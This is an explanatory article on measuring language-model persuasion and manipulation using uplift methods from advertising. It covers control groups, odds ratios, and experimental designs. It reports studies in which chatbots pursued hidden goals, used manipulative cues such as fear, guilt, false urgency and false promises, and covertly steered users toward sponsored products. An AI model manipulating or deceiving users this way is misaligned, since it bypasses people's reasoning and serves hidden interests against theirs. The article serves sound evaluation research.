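# Measuring manipulative persuasion by language models with the uplift methods of advertising

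## What uplift is and why a persuasion test needs it

Uplift is the difference between an outcome after a treatment and what the outcome would have been without it. The word comes from marketing, where the treatment and outcome are usually an advertisement or mailing and a purchase. Advertisers measure uplift with an incrementality test, in which they withhold the advertisement from a random group of people and compare sales in that group with sales among everyone else. Drug trials use the same logic. Evaluators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face the same kind of question, because these systems talk with very many people and can argue for a product, a policy or a belief.

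Suppose a person discusses a local planning dispute with a chatbot and signs a petition about it that evening. Even the full transcript will not show whether the chatbot caused the signature, because the person may already have had the petition in mind, and may even have started the conversation because of it. The chatbot could have flattered and pressured the person throughout without changing anything.

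### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define a person's uplift using two outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the person has the persuasive conversation, and Y(0) is the outcome if the same person gets the control condition, which is whatever the comparison group receives instead. For a petition, each outcome is 1 if the person signs and 0 if they don't. The person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0). It always depends on the control condition, so the same chatbot might have a large uplift compared with silence but none compared with a good leaflet.

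Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Our signer has Y(1) = 1, but we can't observe Y(0) because that version of the evening never happened.

Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit under study behaves the same way each time and is unaffected by earlier treatments. This is reasonable for a light switch, which can be flicked on and off to see the effect, but not for people, who cannot go back to not having heard an argument. Researchers implicitly make the same kind of assumption when they ask for opinions before and after a conversation and treat the change as the effect. The change equals the effect only if opinions would have stayed the same without the conversation, and simply thinking about a topic for ten minutes may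 shift them.

The other way is to give up on the individual and estimate a mean. The average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over everyone in the trial. The right-hand side is the useful one, because its two means can come from different people. Random assignment makes this legitimate. If a coin flip decides who talks to the chatbot, the flip carries no information about anybody's Y(1) or Y(0). The treated group's mean outcome therefore estimates E[Y(1)] for everyone, the control group's mean estimates E[Y(0)] for everyone, and the difference between them estimates the average effect without bias. This does require that one participant's treatment leaves other participants' outcomes alone. Petitions are slightly awkward on that score: a treated participant may send the link to a friend in the control group, and the friend's signature then shrinks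 the measured effect.

The coin flip is just as uninformative within any subgroup, so a trial also identifies the conditional effect,

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the mean uplift among people with characteristics x, such as an age band or a level of prior interest. For a yes/no outcome it is the share who act among treated people with those characteristics, minus the share who act among control people with the same ones. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, define the target of an uplift model (a statistical model that predicts conditional effects) in this way. The characteristics have to predate the treatment. Barajas, Bhamidipati and Shanahan (2022), in *Online Advertising Incrementality Testing*, warn advertisers against filtering users on anything the treatment could have altered. An evaluator who compares participants who afterwards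 rated the chatbot trustworthy with those who did not has let the conversation itself do the sorting, and the coin flip no longer protects the comparison.

### A worked example and four kinds of people

Suppose an evaluator recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns 1,000 to a chatbot that argues for the petition and 1,000 to a chat about something unrelated. The petition gets 180 signatures from the first group and 120 from the second. The estimated average effect is 18% − 12% = 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 points. Advertisers often divide this effect by the second group's rate, the baseline, and report a lift of 6/12, or 50%.

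*Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 white paper from the uplift-modelling consultancy Stochastic Solutions, sorts customers into four types by what they would do with and without the treatment. The table applies these types to the petition to show who could be behind those 6 points. Its last two columns give two different populations of 1,000, either of which would produce exactly the trial's result.

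| Response type | Signs after the conversation? | Signs without it? | Number if the chatbot puts nobody off | Number if it puts off as many as the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | yes | no | 60 | 180 |
| Sure things | yes | yes | 120 | 0 |
| Lost causes | no | no | 820 | 700 |
| Sleeping dogs | no | yes | 0 | 120 |

In both columns, 180 people sign after the conversation and 120 sign without it. The trial shows that persuadables outnumber sleeping dogs by 60 per 1,000, but not whether the chatbot won over 60 people and lost none or won over 180 and lost 120. It also cannot identify individual persuadables, because a person who signs after the conversation could instead be a sure thing. The types are a simplification, since a real person has some probability of signing and the conversation shifts it.

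In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the economists Jun and Lee (2018) define the persuasion rate as the share who would act after the message among those who would not act without it. If there are no sleeping dogs (people who would act only without the message), we can calculate this rate from the trial. It is the average effect divided by the share who would not act without the message, which is 0.06/0.88, or about 7%.

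The petition question is whether the chatbot caused a signature we have already observed. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, define the backward persuasion rate as the share of people who acted after exposure who would not have acted without it. If there are no sleeping dogs (their "no-backlash" condition), this rate is 0.06/0.18, so the chatbot was decisive for one in three treated signers. Without that condition, the data permit any rate from one third to 100%, as the last column shows. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) derives similar bounds for the forward rate, which in this example could be anywhere from 7% to 20%. The evaluator can therefore conclude that at least a third of the treated signatures would not exist without the conversation, but not whether our signer's is one of them.

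Radcliffe and Surry report a case of backlash in which a mobile phone company's campaign to retain customers raised the share leaving from 9% to 10%. When the company contacted only a selected 30% of customers, the share leaving fell below 8%. The contact evidently kept some customers and drove others away. A chatbot arguing about politics could plausibly have the same mixed effect. If so, an average effect near zero might hide considerable movement in both directions.

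Conditional effects show some of the differences between people that the average hides. Suppose 300 people in each group had signed some other petition in the past year. Of these past signers, 96 sign after the conversation and 90 without it, an uplift of 2 points. Of the other 700, 84 sign after the conversation and 30 without it, an uplift of nearly 8 points. Past signers are much more likely to sign after talking to the chatbot (32% against 12%), but the chatbot raises their signing rate less. A single trial of this size could not establish the contrast, since the 2-point estimate has a margin of about 7 points either way, but the pattern is familiar in marketing.

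Stochastic Solutions, which had uplift software to promote, reports a case from a North American bank, with the figures altered slightly for confidentiality. In a first, untargeted mailing, 1.1% of the customers who received the letter bought the product, against 0.9% of those who did not receive it. The bank then mailed the 30% of customers whom a conventional model rated most likely to buy after a letter, and this second mailing produced no extra sales. The model had selected "sure things", customers who would have bought without the letter. An evaluator who looks for susceptible people among those who most often do what the chatbot suggested risks the same mistake.

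### Why advertisers came to distrust correlations

An evaluator without a control group might compare people who happened to talk to the chatbot with people who did not. The gap between them has two parts:

observed gap = average effect among those who talked + difference in what the two groups would have done anyway.

Suppose 30% of the people who discussed the dispute with the chatbot signed, and 5% of everyone else did. If 27% of the first group would have signed anyway, then 3 points of the 25-point gap are uplift and the other 22 are selection, but we can't separate the two using the observed data.

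Advertisers had a strong commercial reason to find out how large the selection part could be. In a 2015 paper, Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported large field experiments on the advertisements that eBay bought alongside search results. People who click on such an advertisement often buy, but many of them would have gone to eBay anyway, and those who searched for the company by name almost certainly would have. In the experiments, returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had implied, and advertisements on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit.

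*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether better data and better statistics could have removed the selection, and the test was about as generous as anyone is likely to run. It used 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7 million users each. Facebook had randomly split each advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Whenever the advertisement won the auction for space on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. Comparing the two groups gave an experimental estimate of the advertisement's effect.

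The researchers then analysed the test groups alone, as if there had been no experiment. In a typical test group, 77% of users had seen the advertisement. The researchers compared them with the users who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. One method, matching, compared users with similar estimated chances of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, modelled both who saw it and who went on to act. The median lifts were as follows.

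| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the better method overstated the median lift almost fivefold, and its estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in about three quarters of all comparisons. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error to how people come to see an advertisement. Heavy internet users are more likely both to be on Facebook when it runs and to buy things online, and the delivery system targets users who are predicted to act. They consider this more a data problem than a method problem, because the platform does not keep the auction-by-auction records needed to adjust for it. Their sample covers only large campaigns by advertisers who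 chose to experiment, so the exact ratios may not apply to other campaigns.

They may not carry over to chatbots, but the mechanism probably does. People decide whether to raise a topic with a chatbot, how long to stay on it and how warmly to respond, and the chatbot adapts its replies to what they write. Someone who has a long, agreeable conversation and then signs may have agreed from the start. A developer with chat logs would have to adjust for what each user already believed and intended, and its records of this would probably be no better than Facebook's records of its users' habits.

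### Persuasion, manipulation and what a test measures

Random assignment can show that a conversation had an effect, but not that the chatbot manipulated anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as the part of persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining the person's reasoning, for example by deception or exaggerated fear. A chatbot that presents accurate evidence and one that frightens people with invented statistics could both produce an uplift of 6 points, so telling them apart requires separate tests of how the influence worked.

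It also matters whether a trial tests what a model can do when instructed to manipulate people or what it tends to do without that instruction. Evaluators call the second its propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues examined both in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In one condition they told the model, Gemini 3 Pro, to use particular manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another they gave it the hidden goal but no techniques, and told it not to deceive. Participants in the control condition read information cards.

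They measured propensity separately from efficacy, which is how far the conversations changed beliefs or behaviour relative to that control. More frequent use of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict greater efficacy. This is a strong reason not to use a count of techniques in transcripts in place of a control group.

A third quantity is how much influence reaches people in ordinary use. Neither condition measures this, because in both the researchers gave the model a goal to pursue. It depends on how often persuasive conversations occur and how much effect each one has. Suppose that in one in a thousand of ten million weekly conversations, the model argues unprompted for a petition and raises the chance of signing by 2 percentage points. That makes 200 extra signatures. If the model did so in a tenth of conversations, the same 2 points would mean 20,000. A laboratory trial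 estimates only the 2 points, and only for recruited participants, who may respond differently from people who would have had those conversations on their own.

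## Choosing the control condition

We can't interpret the 2 percentage points in that example without knowing what the comparison group received. The same conversations and signatures could amount to an uplift of 6 points if the comparison group had no conversation, and none if it talked to last year's version of the same chatbot.

### What advertisers show the control group

For the control group, an advertiser can withhold the advertisement and let the next one in line fill the space, or fill the space with an unrelated public-service advertisement. In *Ghost Ads*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) use the example of a campaign for Louboutin shoes, with an appeal for a sea turtle charity as the public-service advertisement.

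If Louboutin withholds its advertisement from the control group, some of the space goes to rival shoemakers, who may win the customer. The comparison then estimates what Louboutin would lose by not advertising, including customers who would go to rivals. If an unrelated appeal about turtles fills the space instead of rivals' advertisements, the comparison estimates the effect of the shoe advertisement relative to a neutral one. This understates the total effect of an advertisement that works mainly by keeping rivals out of the space.

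Public-service advertisements became popular as controls partly because they show which control users would have seen the product advertisement. Analysts can then drop everyone who saw neither advertisement. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which dropping these people, along with purchases made before the first exposure, improved precision as much as increasing the sample size by 110% would have.

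The method has two drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the turtle advertisements, and modern advertising platforms learn who responds to each advertisement. They show the shoe advertisement to people who click on shoes and the turtle advertisement to people who click on nature, so the two sets of viewers stop being comparable even though the original split was random. Barajas and colleagues warn that this bias appears after a few weeks of testing. "Ghost ads" avoid this bias by logging when a control user would have seen the advertisement.

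### Controls for a conversation

A persuasive conversation could change an outcome through contact with a chatbot, a few minutes of attention to the subject, new information, the back-and-forth (interactivity), or the model's instruction to persuade (persuasive intent). Each control condition removes the effects of some of these from the comparison.

| Control condition | What still differs between the groups |
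|---|---|
| No conversation | All of the above |
| Neutral chat on another subject | Attention to the subject, information about it, discussion of it, persuasive intent |
| Static text with the same slant | Contact with a chatbot, interactivity, any extra information in the conversation |
| Balanced chat on the same subject | Persuasive intent, including a one-sided choice of information |
| Human persuader | Everything the model and that person do differently |
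| Earlier model | Whatever changed between the two versions |

**No conversation.** In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants in the control condition went straight to their final decision. This control gives the full effect of having the conversation, but some of that effect may come from merely thinking about the subject rather than from persuasion. Participants who have just discussed a planning dispute with a chatbot can also guess what the researchers are looking for and may answer accordingly. Outside the laboratory, people who don't use a chatbot usually do something else, such as search the web or ask a friend, much as Louboutin's customers see a rival's shoes.

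**A neutral chat** is the nearest equivalent of the turtle appeal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave its control group a conversation with an AI about a non-political topic. Both groups then spend time typing to a chatbot, so the effects of novelty and effort cancel out. The groups still differ in their attention to the subject being studied and in their chance to guess the study's purpose. A dull control chat may also lose more participants than a lively persuasive one, which would make those who finish in each group no longer comparable.

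**Static text with the same slant** is a control for measuring what conversation adds to argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o and others talked with the model. The conversation moved opinion by 2.94 points, or 41%, more than the message did, which implies that the message moved it by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. With GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. Some of the gap may come from added information rather than interactivity, because a conversation can contain far more information than a 200-word message.

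**A balanced chat on the same subject** comes closest to isolating persuasive intent. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* made a similar comparison between two chat conditions that differed only in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), with one prompt making the chatbot more sycophantic. Making the control chat balanced is difficult. In that experiment, the default opening message told the chatbot which way the participant was leaning, so even the ordinary version could have reinforced the lean. If the control chat pushes people in the same direction as the persuasive one, the measured uplift will be too small. Evaluators can check for this with a no-conversation group, which this experiment also had.

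Each participant went through all three conditions over ten randomly ordered tasks. This design requires fewer participants, but a conversation in one task may affect a participant's decisions in later ones.

Using **a human persuader** as the control shows whether the model persuades people more effectively than other people can, though the result depends heavily on which persuaders the evaluator hires.

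An earlier model is the natural control for a developer deciding whether a release adds risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with flashcards of common arguments, in a study with 610 participants. Both models differed significantly from the flashcards on most measures of belief and behaviour, but not from each other. The report describes Gemini 3 Pro as more effective than the non-AI baseline, with no significant uplift over prior models.

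Both statements can be true, but the comparison with the predecessor is easier to misread. A study of a few hundred people can miss a real difference between two models. Small differences also accumulate. If each of five releases adds 2 points, no comparison between consecutive models looks alarming, but the fifth model is 10 points above the starting point. Comparing every model with the same flashcards would reveal this drift.

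### How a strong control shrinks an effect

In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with three controls of increasing strength. They randomly divided 915 US adults who had never had bowel cancer screening into four groups. One group talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that encouraged screening. The other three groups read a short story about a cat and a dog, a patient leaflet by medical experts, or a single message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to the reader. Everyone spent at least three minutes on the task, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take a stool test within a year.

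| Control | Chatbot's uplift in intention to take a stool test |
|---|---|
| Short story | 13.8 points |
| Expert leaflet | about 6 points |
| Single AI message | about 1 point |

The 13.8 is the relevant figure for a health service that currently sends patients nothing, and the 6 for one that already posts a good leaflet. The 1 matters to a service choosing between a chatbot and a cheaper letter, but it is the least certain. Its 90% interval runs from about −3 to 5, so the trial did not establish either that the chatbot works better than the message or that the two are equivalent. The trial also did not isolate the effect of interactivity, because the chatbot wrote about 1,200 words on average, nearly twice the length of the message.

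Sehgal and colleagues consider the leaflet comparison more credible than the story comparison. Participants knew what kind of material they had received and reported their own intentions straight afterwards, so a wish to give the expected answer could have inflated the larger effect found against the story. In addition, 5.6% of the chatbot group failed to finish, compared with 2% of the story group, but the results barely changed when the researchers assumed that people who dropped out had not changed their minds.

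A small uplift over a strong control does not show that a chatbot poses little risk of manipulation. The chatbot moved intentions by nearly 14 points whichever control it is compared with, and a developer who wanted a low uplift could get one by choosing a more persuasive leaflet as the control.

### A worked case: selling books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built several controls into one design. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US, who each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Unknown to most participants, the software randomly marked a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. There were five conditions, with about 400 people in each:

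- **Search placement:** an ordinary search engine put the sponsored books at the top of each page.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed the sponsored book first in a row of recommendations, and described all the books neutrally.
- **Active persuasion:** the display was the same, but the chatbot had instructions to steer people towards sponsored books.
- **Persuasion with labels:** the researchers added a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
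- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade without letting the participant notice.

The chatbot alternated among five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models did not differ significantly from one another within any condition.

The random marking provides a baseline of its own. Take a participant who wants a particular thriller and will choose it whatever the chatbot writes. The chatbot's search tool returns five books, including the thriller, and marks one of the five at random. The chance that it marks the thriller is one in five. The same holds for any other book, popular or obscure, so

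P(chosen book is sponsored) = Σ P(choose book b) × 1/5 = 1/5

whenever promotion has no influence. (The search engine marked two books in every ten, which gives the same result.) Participants do not have to choose at random for this to work, because the marking is random. If the researchers had sponsored bestsellers instead, many people would have picked a sponsored book without any push. These are the "sure things" of the petition example, and only a separate control group could have revealed how many there were.

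The table gives the uplift in each condition against three controls. The last two columns come from unrounded rates, so some entries differ by 0.1 from what the rounded rates would give.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Points above chance (20%) | Points above search placement | Points above chat placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.4 | – | −4.4 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 6.8 | 4.4 | – |
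| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.5 | 33.1 | 28.6 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 | 18.3 | 13.8 |

The abstract's claim that persuasion "nearly triples" sponsored choices compares active persuasion with search placement, so it combines the effect of switching from a search engine to a chatbot with the effect of the instruction to persuade. Chat placement is the better control for persuasive intent because it keeps the display and the order of the books the same. Compared with chat placement, active persuasion increased sponsored choices by 34.4 points, with an interval of 25 to 43 after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of control matters little here because moving from search to chat added only 4.4 points, which could be chance, but the researchers had to run the chat-placement condition to find that out.

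Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with labels than without, but the interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels might have done nothing or might have removed a good part of the effect. Salvi and colleagues ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the label and concealment conditions two weeks later, so comparisons between the two batches also assume that the same sort of people signed up for both. Comparisons with the 20% baseline don't need this assumption, because the random marking took place within every session.

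After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 in cash. They also reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice between book and cash again. In the table, "detection accuracy" is the share of a participant's named books that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias.

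| Condition | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

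Measures of whether people detect bias also need a control, because about one person in nine reported bias even under search placement, and these people identified the sponsored books hardly better than chance. The share who noticed anything was only 4 percentage points higher under concealed persuasion than under chat placement, a difference that is not statistically significant. But those who noticed something under concealed persuasion identified the sponsored books with 68% accuracy, so some of them had evidently seen real steering.

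The share of people who kept the book did not differ significantly between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, since people who had merely gone along with a suggestion should have readily taken the money. The result counts against mere compliance. But keeping the book is a coarse measure of how much people valued their choice, because more than 60% in every condition preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

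After the explanation, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion condition, which the researchers attribute to a reaction against manipulation. But it also fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement condition, where the chatbot had not argued for anything. The extra fall of about 2 points in the persuasion conditions is within the margin of error, so much of the reaction may have been to hidden sponsorship in a chatbot rather than to persuasion. Most people stood by their choice. For example, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book in the active persuasion condition switched to cash.

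The experiment covered one cheap product and one session, and participants did not spend their own money. Random sponsorship helped measurement, but it probably made it harder for the chatbot to persuade participants. An advertiser who matched promoted books to each reader's tastes might persuade more people.

### Odds ratios and percentage points

Many persuasion evaluations, including those of Akbulut and colleagues, report odds ratios. The odds of an action are the share of people who take it divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. In the petition example, the odds of signing are 0.18/0.82 in the treated group and 0.12/0.88 in the control group, so the difference of 6 percentage points corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.6.

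An odds ratio alone does not show how many people changed their beliefs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, but does not give the underlying percentages. The percentage-point increase implied by 3.6 depends on how many people in the control group changed their beliefs.

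| Rate in the control group | Rate in the treated group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 15.9% | 10.9 points |
| 20% | 47.4% | 27.4 points |
| 50% | 78.3% | 28.3 points |
| 90% | 97.0% | 7.0 points |

The same published figure could therefore describe 250 extra people in every 10,000 or more than 2,800.

Readers also tend to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of people. Among participants in the screening trial who started with low intentions, the single AI message multiplied the odds of crossing the midpoint of the scale by 4.4. Sehgal and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that 20% would have crossed anyway. The message would then raise the share to about 52%, which is 2.6 times as many people rather than 4.4 times, or roughly 3,200 more per 10,000. If only 5% would have crossed anyway, the gain would be about 1,400 per 10,000.

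An odds ratio can be more convenient than a difference in percentage points for comparing groups with very different starting rates. An increase of 28 points is impossible in a group where 90% already act, whereas an odds ratio never pushes a rate above 100%. Evaluators should report the odds ratio together with the rate in each group and the difference in percentage points. Salvi and colleagues had planned to use a logistic model but chose a linear one so that their estimates would be in percentage points, and found that the two gave virtually identical results.

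### A procedure for picking controls

1. **Write down the alternative.** Decide what people would get if they did not have this conversation. For the planning petition that might be a campaign leaflet, a web search or an older chatbot.
2. **Choose the main control to match the claim.** For a claim about persuasive intent, use the same model, subject, interface and approximate length, and change only the instruction to persuade. For a claim about a new release, use the previous model with the same instructions.
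3. **Add a weak control that stays the same from one study to the next.** A no-conversation or neutral-chat group shows the total effect, and reveals whether the main control is itself persuasive.
4. **Randomize the target where possible.** If the model can argue for any of several equally acceptable options, pick one at random for each participant. As with the sponsored books, this gives a known chance baseline.
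5. **Run all the groups at the same time, and count the dropouts in each.**
6. **Name the main comparison before collecting data.** Otherwise an evaluator with three controls can choose among three effects afterwards.
7. **Report the rate in every group,** then the difference in percentage points with its interval, and the odds ratio last. Put the control in the same sentence as the uplift: "34 points more than a chatbot that listed the same books neutrally".

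## Separating manipulation from honest persuasion

Even a well-chosen control group shows only that a conversation changed people's minds or actions, and by how much. Accurate evidence and invented statistics can produce the same uplift, and recruiting more people would not help tell them apart. To attribute an effect to manipulation, an evaluator needs a different comparison group or separate evidence about how the chatbot influenced people.

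### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the attack on a person's ability to reason and decide. By their definition, all manipulation causes process harm, even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or action and the change is bad for the person. They use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm.

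A manipulative method and a bad result can occur separately. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, contrasts a model that uses facts to lead someone to a better health decision with one that uses fear to push someone into a worse one. These examples differ in both method and result. But a chatbot could also use an invented statistic to frighten a smoker into quitting, which is process harm with a good result. Or it could accurately describe a fund to someone who then invests and loses money, which is a bad result without manipulation.

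The distinction also matters in law, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically set out to cause such harm, so they measure small stand-ins, such as a changed preference between two invented products. These stand-ins don't show whether the change was bad for the participant. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", since honest arguments may have contributed to it.

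A quiz gives a clearer measure of outcome harm because the right answer is known. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a correct or an incorrect answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy when it argued for correct answers and lowered it when it argued for incorrect ones. It was more persuasive in both directions than humans with an incentive to persuade. The design can't show whether the misled participants were reasoning badly or had reasonably trusted a confident source.

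### An arm that differs only in technique

To measure what manipulation adds, a trial needs at least three groups, or arms: a control condition (C), honest persuasion towards some goal (H), and manipulative persuasion towards the same goal (M). If each letter stands for the share of people who change their minds,

M − C = (M − H) + (H − C).

The left-hand side is the uplift that a two-arm trial measures. H − C is the uplift from honest argument, and M − H is the additional uplift from manipulative technique. For M − H to measure this, the two persuasive arms should match in everything else, including the model, goal, conversation length and relevant facts.

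*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) comes close to this in one respect. Each of its 120 participants completed twelve tasks, and the control responses were similar in meaning to the manipulative ones but lacked the manipulative framing. This matching works well for techniques such as false urgency, which a chatbot can add to an otherwise unchanged set of facts. It works less well for deception, because removing a false claim also removes information the listener believed.

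Even with perfect matching, M − H could be zero when some people were manipulated. Someone may have given in to an invented threat when honest evidence would also have convinced them. That person ends up with the same belief in either arm, so the manipulation adds nothing to efficacy but still causes process harm.

### The Google DeepMind trials

The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are closer to this three-arm design than most. Each of the three countries had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Results differed between countries, but the figures here pool them. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. In the policy experiments they considered a national issue, such as federal funding for public broadcasting in the US. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe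 fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two fictitious supplements.

About a third of the participants in each domain read the control cards, which also favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model. The researchers called the condition "explicit steering" when the model's prompt listed manipulative techniques, or cues, and "non-explicit steering" when it gave only the hidden goal and ruled out deception.

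The researchers tracked eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model checked every response in the policy experiments for these cues and found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

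These rates depend on the judge, which matched expert labels on 95% of clear examples. On a harder set, made up largely of borderline cases, it matched ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed slightly more with the judge than with the ordinary raters, but agreed poorly with both. The difference between the arms is large enough to leave little doubt that it is real, but the exact rates are uncertain.

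The rates are also per response, so the non-explicit arm contained more manipulation than 8.8% may suggest. If cues occurred independently in five responses, 37% of non-explicit conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84% of explicit ones. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Either way, both arms contained some manipulation, so the trial compares a higher level with a lower one.

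The table gives the results for beliefs as percentages calculated from the published counts. Among people who began on the side opposite the promoted one, a belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint. Among people who began neutral or on the promoted side, a belief "strengthened" if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the promoted extreme. A dagger marks differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

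| Outcome | Explicit | Non-explicit | Cards | Explicit minus cards | Explicit minus non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, policy | about 49% | 45.7% | 31.5% | about 18† | about 3.5 |
| Flipped, finance | 65.1% | 62.3% | 35.2% | 30.0† | 2.8 |
| Flipped, health | 55.1% | 40.7% | 46.3% | 8.7† | 14.4† |
| Strengthened, policy | 56.2% | 55.1% | 46.8% | 9.4† | 1.1 |
| Strengthened, finance | 49.1% | 41.7% | 16.8% | 32.2† | 7.4† |
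| Strengthened, health | 58.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 1.0 | 8.7† |

For flipped beliefs, the two comparisons rank the domains in opposite orders. Finance has by far the largest uplift over cards, at 30.0 points, but the model achieved 27.1 of those points without the instruction to manipulate. In health, the uplift over cards is only 8.7 points, and without that instruction the model did 5.6 points worse than the cards, though this difference was not significant. The instruction is associated with an extra 14.4 points in health (95% interval roughly 8 to 21), about 11.5 points more than in finance (interval roughly 3 to 20). For strengthened beliefs, the instruction is associated with similar increases in health and finance, so the contrast between the two domains comes mainly from flipped beliefs.

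Health shows the largest effect of the three domains in the comparison that comes closer to isolating manipulation. King reports that the model was least effective at manipulating people on health topics, but this is true of the comparison with cards.

Differences in actions were smaller. In the policy experiments, 40.3% of people agreed to sign a petition under explicit steering, 38.8% under non-explicit steering and 33.6% after reading cards. In finance, 62.3%, 59.9% and 52.1% respectively invested a bonus payment. Both steering arms differed significantly from the cards in policy and finance, but not from each other. In health, neither arm significantly changed whether people sought advice or gave up money for a trial of the supplement.

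### What else the prompts changed

The trial doesn't establish that manipulation works on health decisions and adds little to financial ones, because the two prompts differed in more than manipulative technique. One listed cues to use, and the other prohibited deception. The 14.4 points could therefore come from emotional pressure, false claims about the supplements, or some other change in how the model wrote.

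Participants' ratings suggest that the explicit chatbot may have been more persuasive on health partly because it was more competent. In the health experiments, people rated it 3.32 for knowledge and 3.16 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 and 2.71 for the non-explicit chatbot. In finance and policy, both chatbots scored around 4 or above, with small differences between them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to its instructions and hold a less engaging conversation. If the explicit prompt reduced this effect, part of the 14.4 points reflects the advantage of a competent chatbot over a poor one. The ratings can't confirm this, though, because people gave them after the conversation and may have thought better of a chatbot that had convinced them.

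The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which helps explain the small uplift over them. They took the form of reviews by other users, and 57.7% of people who read them strengthened their belief, compared with 16.8% for the finance cards. The cards' persuasiveness doesn't affect the comparison between the two chatbots.

The judge scored cues only in the policy experiments, so nobody knows whether explicit steering produced more manipulation in health than in finance. In the policy experiments, a difference of 21.5 percentage points in the share of responses with cues came with a difference of about 3.5 points in flipped beliefs. The interval for the second difference is roughly −3 to 10 points, so the extra cues may have had no effect or a worrying one.

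The non-explicit arm was not fully honest persuasion either. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals, but the model hid its goal in both arms. None of the experiments had an arm in which the chatbot stated its goal and then argued with accurate evidence.

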